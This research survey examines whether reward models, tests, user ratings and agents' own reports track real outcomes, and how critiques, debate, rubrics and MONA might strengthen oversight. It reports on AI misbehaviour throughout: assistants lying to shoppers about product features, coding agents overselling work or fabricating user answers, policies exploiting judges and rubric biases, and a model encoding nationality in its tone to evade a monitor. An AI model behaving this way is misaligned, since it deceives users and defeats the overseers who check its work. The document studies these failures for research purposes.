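The researchers then trained two policies with each of five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, one under ordinary conditions and one with the same kinds of noise. GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers. The correlation between a reward model's risk and the win rate of its noise-trained policy was −0.88, so riskier reward models tended to lead to worse results under noise.

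This is the strongest correlation of the three, but choosing reward models from the two extremes tends to raise it. The outcome is also relative, so a reward model that produced equally poor policies with and without noise would appear safe. The study supports checking a reward model under conditions like those in training, but it doesn't show that a steady reward model leads to good answers.

### Test results and maintainers' decisions

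The maintainers of a software project decide which changes enter its code. They want a change to work and to be readable and easy to build on later. Tests usually check only whether the change works, and often only in part.

In a small 2025 comparison by METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests in 38% of cases, but reviewers found none of the passing code ready to merge.

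The larger comparison is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. On average, the share they would have merged was 24 percentage points below the test score. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that they would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the passing changes, depending on the model.

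Strict reviewers may have rejected some good changes. To account for this, METR mixed in human-written changes known to be good, without telling the reviewers which ones they were. Suppose maintainers accept 70% of these and 35% of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The AI-written changes are then accepted at half the human rate, so they do half as well as their test results imply. METR found that roughly half of the passing changes would still be rejected after adjusting for this kind of noise.

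The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to do the main job. A change that fails at its main job is a false positive whatever the trainer intended, but one that works and is hard to read is a false positive only if the trainer wanted code that a project would accept. The figure of one half combines these cases, so we can't tell from it how often code that didn't work passed the tests.

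The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025. They also had no chance to revise their code after a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor would, so METR doesn't describe the gap as a fundamental limit on what they can do.

A benchmark could grade each change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. But if its tasks differed from METR's, a high score wouldn't show that the gap between how many changes pass tests and how many maintainers would merge had narrowed. To show that, someone would have to grade the same new changes both by tests and by maintainers' standards.

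Even a maintainer's decision is a form of approval, since it comes before anyone has used the code. Checking whether the project later has to remove or repair the change would come closer to measuring the intended effect. METR couldn't do this because the benchmark's tasks come from faults the projects had already fixed.

### Satisfied users and what they received

Users who rate a conversation as soon as it ends are partly predicting how well the advice will turn out, and the system they are rating can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used simulated shopping assistants to study the consequences.

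In each test, a simulated customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had three products to choose from. The assistant could see all the features and prices, but the customer had to ask about the features. After the conversation, the customer bought one product or none. The researchers defined the customer's true utility as:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
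- −1 if the product lacked the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid

A customer who pays $1,500 when a suitable product costs $1,200 therefore gets 0.8.

A language model with 70 billion parameters played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, which produced 10,000 comparisons for training. In the standard version, it compared them as soon as the customer had decided what to buy. In the hindsight version, it first learned the simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement. The researchers trained assistants on each kind of feedback with DPO and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. For an assistant with 7 billion parameters, the results were:

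| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | With hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | With hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. Since no purchase can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. In one example, the assistant trained with immediate feedback claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The assistant trained with hindsight said that none had it.

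In that example, if no product is suitable, an honest assistant leaves the customer disappointed but with a utility of 0. A dishonest one makes a sale, and the customer is delighted until the television arrives but ends up with a utility of −1. The dishonest assistant therefore scores higher on immediate feedback and lower on hindsight feedback. Similar experiments with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same pattern.

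Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the beliefs behind each rating. An immediate rating depends on what the customer believes after the conversation. A hindsight rating depends on an outcome from a world model, which predicts what will happen without using the conversation as input. The assistant can still influence what the customer buys, but what it says can't directly improve the predicted outcome.

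They argue that the world model therefore doesn't need to be very accurate, because its mistakes don't depend on the assistant's claims. When they replaced the large world model with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model, true utility after PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But an assistant could still learn to steer customers towards products that the world model overrates, since the choice of product does affect the simulated outcome.

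How far ahead the evaluator sees matters too. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the evaluator sees N steps of the outcome, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 for 10 steps and 0.05 for 50. Someone who buys the wrong television finds out within a step or two, but the effects of bad career advice might take hundreds of steps to appear. A simulation that long would probably contain many more mistakes.

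The researchers also tested the assistants with 200 people. Each participant shopped in one of ten scenarios with an assistant trained by DPO on one kind of feedback. Participants rated the assistant, learned whether the product met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
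|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants and might have chosen the worse one. People's immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the assistant trained with hindsight, but not for the other.

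These are the clearest results so far on how satisfaction can differ from benefit, and the difference was large. But the participants chose among hypothetical products and read replies that the researchers had generated in advance. There were only ten scenarios, so the result depends on a fairly small set of replies. All the training feedback came from a language model, and it was probably more favorable than feedback from real shoppers would have been.

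People can misjudge a tool's benefits even when nobody has trained it on their ratings. In another METR study from 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. If they had rated the tools on perceived time savings, they would have given good ratings to tools that slowed them down.

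METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested that AI had begun to save time. With AI, tasks took about 18% less time for developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, although both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to take part or held back tasks on which they expected it to help. The original finding of a slowdown may therefore be out of date, but the follow-up doesn't show that developers have become better at judging how much time AI saves them.

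### Agents' reports of their own success

People who use coding agents often read the final message more carefully than the code, so they in effect treat the agent's own report as a score and may base their ratings on it.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published by the AI research organisation Transluce in August 2026, examined how often coding agents' reports on their own work are misleading in real use. A language model reviewed about 8,600 coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. It looked for overselling, which means that the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the session supported. The model counted a case only if the agent could easily have given an accurate report.

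| Source of sessions | Sessions | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Transluce classed a case as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one such case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a project, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent made up an answer for each one and saved the answers as the user's decisions, until the user asked where they had come from. In a milder case, an agent listed a new link on a web page as "verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page. The agent had written the link into the code and the update had gone through, so the claim was probably true.

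The 34.7% isn't a failure rate, because it includes the milder case, overselling, in which a report went further than the evidence. Some of those reports will have been correct. The judge also counted sessions in which the agent made one misleading claim and later corrected it.

The sixfold difference between the two sources makes it hard to generalise from either. They involved different users, tasks and models, and most of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6. A second language model challenged every severe verdict, but not the milder ones. Transluce also found omissions harder to detect than false statements, so the judge may have missed some misleading reports.

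In *Frontier AI Newsletter 78*, Turing, a company that sells AI training data, analysed agents' attempts at a set of difficult computing tasks. The agents claimed success in 80.6% of the attempts that succeeded and 84.3% of those that failed. Youden's index, the difference between these two rates, is −0.04, so a claim of success carried almost no information. If half of all attempts succeed, an attempt that the agent calls successful has a 49% chance of having succeeded.

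Many of these agents had run checks before they claimed success. In one case, an agent wrote a program that stores copies of data on several machines. It correctly reported that all 14 of its tests had passed, but none of them covered a machine that missed an instruction to delete something, and in that situation the deleted data came back. Turing also found that when a result missed a numerical target stated in the task, agents confidently approved it 77% of the time. Turing concludes that more checking by the same agent won't solve the problem, because an agent that misunderstands a task will usually write tests with the same misunderstanding.

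Turing profits when developers buy data to fix such failures, and it chose tasks on which current models still fail, so success reports on everyday work are probably more informative than on those tasks. But its results cover a case that Transluce's judge wouldn't count as overselling, in which an agent mistakes a wrong result for a correct one and nothing in the session contradicts it. Training agents to report only what they have evidence for would make their reports more honest, but users would still need an independent check of whether the work succeeded.

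### Where scores did track outcomes

Scores were a good guide to real outcomes in several of these comparisons. People's immediate ratings of the shopping assistant followed true utility once the assistant had learned to tell the truth. The raters were ordinary shoppers in both groups, but their ratings became informative because they had accurate information when they rated. Similarly, in the earlier experiments, when Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness, the models' wrong answers misled people much less often.

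In the cases where high scores matched real outcomes, evaluators also had information that the system couldn't distort. A simulated customer who learns that the television lacks 8K resolution no longer depends on the assistant's description. A proof checker doesn't depend on a model's explanation of its proof. By contrast, an agent that writes both a program and its tests controls most of the evidence for its report.

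Light optimisation also helped. All six of Ma's reward models improved the answers when they were used only to choose among 16, including the one that did the most damage in reinforcement learning. The policy that produced those answers was unchanged, so it had not been trained to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues found a similar early improvement in their experiments with synthetic gold rewards.

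Scores matched real outcomes better when the outcomes were close to what the scores measured. Passing tests is better evidence that code works in the tested cases than that a maintainer will accept it, and neither passing tests nor being accepted shows that the code will still work next year. Reward models were also more reliable in maths and code than in chat and safety, perhaps because it is clearer in maths and code which changes to an answer should affect its score.

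These explanations fit the cases, but the studies didn't vary one feature at a time. The shopping experiment came closest by changing only the feedback. The others differ in tasks, models and outcomes, so nobody can yet say how much each feature contributes.

### A study that follows the work

A better study would record several scores for the same piece of work and later check how the work turned out. For a coding agent, researchers could save the test results, a reward model's score, the user's immediate rating and the agent's own report. Six months later, experts who hadn't seen those scores would check whether the change was still in use, whether it had caused faults and whether it had done what the user needed. For advice, they would ask what the user did and how it turned out.

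The sample would have to include work with low scores. If researchers followed only the work that users approved, they could estimate how much of it succeeded, but not how much good work users had rejected. Researchers should also select cases at random, because people are more likely to report a disaster than an ordinary success. To estimate a success rate to within 2 percentage points, they would need about 2,400 cases in each group they wanted to compare.

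AI companies have enough users to compare scores with real outcomes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, and a 1% sample would contain 4,000 cases. Finding out what happened after a session ended is harder, because it requires users' permission and a good deal of expert time.

Researchers would also need to repeat the study at several stages of training against one of the scores, because a single snapshot can't show whether optimisation has weakened that score. Each version of the model would need to receive a random share of the same kinds of work. Existing studies of reward-model benchmarks used six to ten reward models, but researchers would need about 30 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

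The most useful result would be the share of high-scoring work that succeeds at each stage of training. Critics of approval as a reward signal should expect this share to fall as training continues, and to fall most where users can't see the result for months. Defenders should expect it to hold steady or rise if developers keep collecting new judgements. A developer with these figures for one kind of work would know how far to trust scores for that work, and would have a reason to measure again before relying on scores for another kind.

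## Whether stronger evaluators can close the gap

Developers can learn how far to trust scores by comparing them with real outcomes, but many outcomes arrive too late for training. For some work, no unaided person could recognise a good result even after it arrived. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, observes that even an expert would find it very difficult to judge the full output of an autonomous agent. Researchers in the field of scalable oversight therefore use AI systems to help people, or weaker models, supervise stronger models.

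People who hope stronger evaluators can close the gap rely partly on the fact that a flaw is usually easier to confirm than to find. An accountant might need a week to find one false entry in a company's books, but only a minute to confirm it once a colleague gives the page number. Progress in AI can also improve evaluators, since a developer who can train a stronger policy can train a stronger critic too.

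Some evidence suggests that checking is easier than solving for language models as well. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested models that could solve 60% to 74% of a set of programming or logic problems. The same models were right 76% to 91% of the time when they judged whether a proposed answer was correct. This comparison overstates the advantage of checking, because a model that guesses between two verdicts will often be right.

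### Critiques written by models

The simplest kind of help is a critique, in which a model describes what is wrong with an answer before the evaluator judges it. Elasky and colleagues cite early work by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), who found that critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and code. However, the models sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders's team also found that larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise.

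In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, a strong model proposed an answer, a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also read the proposer's arguments alone, a setup called consultancy. The researchers scored the judge by its F1, averaged over correct and incorrect answers, so that a judge that approved everything would score poorly.

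| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic | How often the judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7 to +14 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +16 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | No significant change | 82%, 31% |
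| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | No significant change | 67%, 53% |

The last column covers cases where the judge reached the right verdict. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge still checked its claims. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of testing it. With only five pairings, it is hard to separate the effects of these two conditions from those of general ability. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a later account that adds maths problems, again reports no benefit for the weakest pairings.

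Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the earlier invented example, where evaluators approved 60% of convincing wrong answers, a 10-point reduction would raise the share of approved answers that are correct from 69% to 73%. That is a worthwhile gain from a single critique, but more than a quarter of approved answers would still be wrong.

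### Debate as a source of reward

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue about a question and rewarding the one a judge picks as the winner. A system that makes a false claim then faces an equally capable opponent that gains by exposing it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes the larger hope that systems trained this way would become honest even on questions too hard for people to judge unaided.

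In experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024), debate helped a judge who couldn't see a passage that the debaters could read. The advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage too, so Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of it came from the debaters retrieving evidence. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after models were trained to win debates, while training a single model to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

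Theorists have worked on a different problem, called the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater may offer a long, persuasive argument that is very hard to evaluate, so the judge can't tell which side is right. Newer protocols reduce this risk in theory, but only under assumptions about what the debaters and the judge can compute.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of debate as a training reward, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, and used an answer key only to measure the results. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model was also trained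 as a critic, and the judge read its critique before voting. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the model earned 0.75 as solver and 0.25 as critic.

Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, and the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solver's solutions contained comments that imitated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

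With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained well correlated with correctness for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held steady after peaking. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the answer key itself reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the steadiness more important than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

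They also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to 50 visible words. A single critique then protected the reward less well, but letting the solver reply to the critique nearly restored the accuracy achieved by training with the normal judge. This gives some support to the idea that more debate can compensate for a weaker evaluator, but the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the solver answered with capital letters and accusations.

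Debate worked only after the researchers limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. The word limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining some real errors, which take more than 150 words to describe.

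In a further experiment, the critic was trained using the answer key. It learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. A critic can therefore detect a flaw that doesn't affect the reward, which is a mild form of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Other results are mixed. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* reports that selecting answers to please a judge lowered accuracy and that adding a critic removed this effect. But according to Kenton and colleagues, a similar study by Wells's team found that the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. One difference is that Wells's starting model could already solve most of the easier problems it was given. Kenton's team think this is why Wells's team weakened the model by limiting the length of its hidden reasoning.

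### Debates with human judges

People may respond to debates differently from model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. The participants then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

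Debate raised the evaluators' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one of the statements. These percentages imply that 92 people judged debates on their own, so the final figure has a margin of error of about 10 points either way and may be little better than chance. If 57.6% is right, the evaluators' Youden's index is about 0.15, which in the model from Rad and colleagues is enough to push training in the right direction, though slowly.

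Trainers could get more accurate verdicts from the same judges by using only those the judges felt sure about. Judges who had read a debate alone or before a group discussion were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when they stated a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But only 27.6% of the judgements met that threshold, and the discarded ones might include most of the hard cases.

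Debate helped model judges much less. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's, from 85.3% to 79.0%. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges could often answer correctly without a debate, so the debate had more chances to mislead them. The debaters were trained for general use rather than to win debates, so the experiment doesn't show how people would cope with debaters that had learned to exploit them.

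### Breaking quality into a list

A rubric tries to make judging easier by replacing one hard question with many simpler ones. Instead of asking whether a medical answer is good, a judge might check whether it names the likely cause, gives the correct dose and says when to see a doctor. If each criterion k has a weight wₖ, and gₖ is 1 when the judge thinks the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

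R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

An answer that meets criteria with weights of 5 and 3 but misses one with a weight of 2 earns 0.8. If a criterion describes a fault, the answer earns that criterion's weight by avoiding the fault.

A rubric-based reward can fail because the verifier misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong verifier agreed on 92% of both.

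To see what the model was learning during training, the researchers looked at criteria that the verifier had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Training verifier | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
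| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving when training ended.

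The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the two made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Both sometimes credited answers that met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug without the required warning. In other cases, they inferred something the answer hadn't stated or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. A better verifier of this kind therefore seems to make fewer mistakes, but still of every type.

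### The self-internalisation gap

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that needs no judge. They let the policy see the rubric and write an answer, y, to a question, x. Then they calculated how probable the policy would find the same answer with and without the rubric in view:

Δ = average of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, rubric)], per token

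If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the self-internalisation gap, Δ, is log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. As training teaches the model to follow the rubric without seeing it, the two probabilities get closer and Δ rises towards zero.

In all four training runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score. With the weak verifier, Δ peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it. A developer could have stopped training at about the right time by watching Δ.

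The gap depends on the policy's own reading of the rubric, though, so it can't reveal faults the rubric doesn't mention. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap was still improving at the end of training, even though other tests suggested the answers had become worse overall.

### Good marks on an incomplete list

In those tests, the three panel models compared answers from before and after training. With the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical questions, but when they judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

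Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the rubrics' criteria. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% rewarded it for being verifiably correct or leaving something out. Listing facts that a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. As the model learned to include more, its answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

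A stronger verifier reduced the loss of quality but didn't prevent it. The medical model's overall quality fell by 2.3 points with the weak verifier and by about 1 point with the strong one. The strong verifier could apply the rubric more accurately, but the rubric had no criterion for penalising padding.

The evidence is limited because both the panel and the judges of overall quality were language models, which may share the verifiers' mistakes, and because the researchers ran each version only once. They also didn't test whether adding more criteria about errors would have solved the problem. Still, the judges preferred the untrained model's shorter answers, even though language-model judges often favour long ones.

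*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a simple improvement in which a random 30% or 50% of the criteria are ignored at each stage of training, so that a policy gains less from learning to exploit any one of them. In tests with models of up to 8 billion parameters, this raised the scores that a stronger judge gave on new kinds of task, with no measurable loss on familiar ones. But removing criteria at random can't add one that was missing from the rubric.

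### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when a policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built CHERRL, a test-bed in which they chose the bias themselves (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). A normal model judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The researchers could then track the normal score and the bonus separately.

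They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with four biases on each of two sets of tasks. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while the normal score levelled off or fell. The time this took varied widely:

| Tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Training step at which hacking began | Odds ratio early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
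| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | A particular format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good answers and in poor ones during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in poor answers. Self-praise had the lowest ratios and took longest to emerge, presumably because answers containing it initially received lower normal scores. A judge's bias may therefore have no visible effect for hundreds of steps and then become dominant, so a short trial run can make a faulty judge look safe.

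The late hacks were also harmful. Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

Wang, Hao and colleagues then built an AI agent that searched the training records for the start of hacking without seeing the separate scores. It compared early and late answers and tested its hypotheses with calculations. The best version came within 20 steps of the true starting point on average and caught all six cases, while simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three. The planted biases were large and appeared one at a time, so real ones would probably be harder to find. The "normal" judge must also have had biases of its own, which the test-bed would count as quality.

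### Approving a step before seeing its result

Critics, debates and rubrics all try to improve the evaluator. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, instead try to stop the policy from learning plans that the evaluator can't follow. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come after it, so an agent can learn to take a harmless-looking step now that makes cheating possible later. MONA trains each step only on

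reward for the step itself + the overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later

The overseer can look as far ahead as possible when making this estimate, but must make it without seeing what actually happens.

In the main experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. Suppose that easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point for correctness, and that the model's code earns 1 point for passing all the easy tests but 0.6 for passing 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training rewards the total, which is 2 with easy tests and 1.6 with thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA rewards the test-writing stage only for the tests' correctness, which earns 1 point either way, so it gives the model no reason to switch to easy tests.

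The results matched this reasoning. Both methods used the same evaluations. The models trained with MONA earned less reward than those trained ordinarily, but their code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decision.

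MONA does nothing to stop a trick that takes only one step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend keeping steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately and combining MONA with other kinds of oversight. A flattering reply is also a single step, so MONA wouldn't have prevented the problems with GPT-4o.

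### Foresight and hindsight

MONA is almost the opposite of hindsight feedback, which made shopping assistants more honest by showing the evaluator a simulated outcome before they rated the conversation. Hindsight feedback corrects an evaluator who believed a false claim, while MONA prevents an agent from arranging the outcome that the evaluator will later see.

Farquhar and colleagues showed how important it is to keep outcomes out of the approval. They repeated the loan experiment with an overseer who rated each summary by giving it to a separate, fixed model and measuring how good the resulting decision was. The summariser learned to influence that model through its tone, and nationality again affected the decisions.

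| | Approval in advance | Judgement after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection | The agent gains nothing by setting up a later trick | A false promise loses its value once the result is known |
| What the trainer gives up | Good strategies that the overseer can't foresee, and correction of the overseer's mistakes | Speed, and protection against an agent that manipulates the outcome or its measurement |
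| Where it fits best | Long tasks in which an agent can affect how people evaluate it | Tasks with quick results that the agent can't tamper with |

A famous move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, shows the drawback of approval in advance. Expert players at first thought the move was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. Silver and Sutton's objection to prejudgement applies fully here, and Farquhar and colleagues accept the loss in exchange for an agent whose plans people can understand. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, since developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

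### Blind spots in common

Helpers add little if they miss the same flaws as the evaluator. Suppose a judge misses 40 of 100 wrong answers, and a critic can point out flaws that the judge will then recognise. If the critic finds 70% of the flaws the judge missed, 12 wrong answers get through. If it was trained on data similar to the judge's and finds 10% of them, 36 get through. The critic might still score equally well in both cases on a test of all 100 answers, because in the second case it could find more of the flaws that the judge already catches.

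Researchers have rarely tested whether critics and judges overlook the same errors. All five pairings in the critique experiment used models from a single developer. In a discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a reader suggested that a critic from the same developer as the judge might overlook the same errors, and the researchers thought this likely. Kenton and colleagues also used a solver, critic and judge with similar designs and training.

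The study by Carro and colleagues offers some evidence that using a variety of model judges helps. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were outnumbered after a debate gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from three companies, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The mixed judges also had instructions to adopt different personas, so the improvement may not have come only from using different models.

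Strong models' work may also become harder for weak evaluators to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested how often small models reached the right answer when given the first part of a stronger model's reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 strong models but ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped. Three reward models gave almost no extra reward for reasoning that weaker models could use, so training on such rewards wouldn't encourage it.

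Roytburg and colleagues report a weak negative correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and this kind of helpfulness. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy and ranked first and third for helpfulness. Across the 12 overall rankings, the correlation is only about −0.17. Capable models can evidently show their work clearly, but developers may have to reward them for it.

Clear reasoning helps only an evaluator who knows enough to check it. On maths problems, weak monitors were better at spotting wrong solutions from models whose reasoning was more helpful. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the monitors didn't know the relevant facts.

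Training away a detectable flaw can also replace it with one that is harder to detect. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to compress malicious code after being penalised for code that a scanner recognised. This risk supports the Qwen Team's claim that verifiers have to keep improving, but it also means that a drop in detected faults isn't enough to show that they have improved.

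### Testing oversight on work that experts can check

The strongest results so far come from maths, programming and logic, where an answer key could have supplied the reward. The next test should use work that has no answer key but that experts can still check, such as literature reviews or plans for laboratory experiments. Researchers would train copies of one policy with the same computing budget, each with a different evaluator: a plain model judge, a judge with a critic, full debate or a rubric. For tasks with many steps, they would add a copy trained with MONA. Experts would then check random outputs from several stages of training without knowing which method had produced them.

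Such a study would take a lot of expert work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 20% and 30%, the experts would need about 290 wrong outputs from each version. If half of all outputs were wrong, they would have to examine nearly 600 from each version.

Researchers would also need to repeat the training with stronger policies, first keeping the judge and critic fixed and then upgrading them. If the hopeful view is right, upgrading the judge and critic will keep the false positive rate low as policies improve. If the rate rises despite the upgrades, evaluators are not keeping up with policies. Using critics from several developers in some runs would show how much of the problem comes from shared training.

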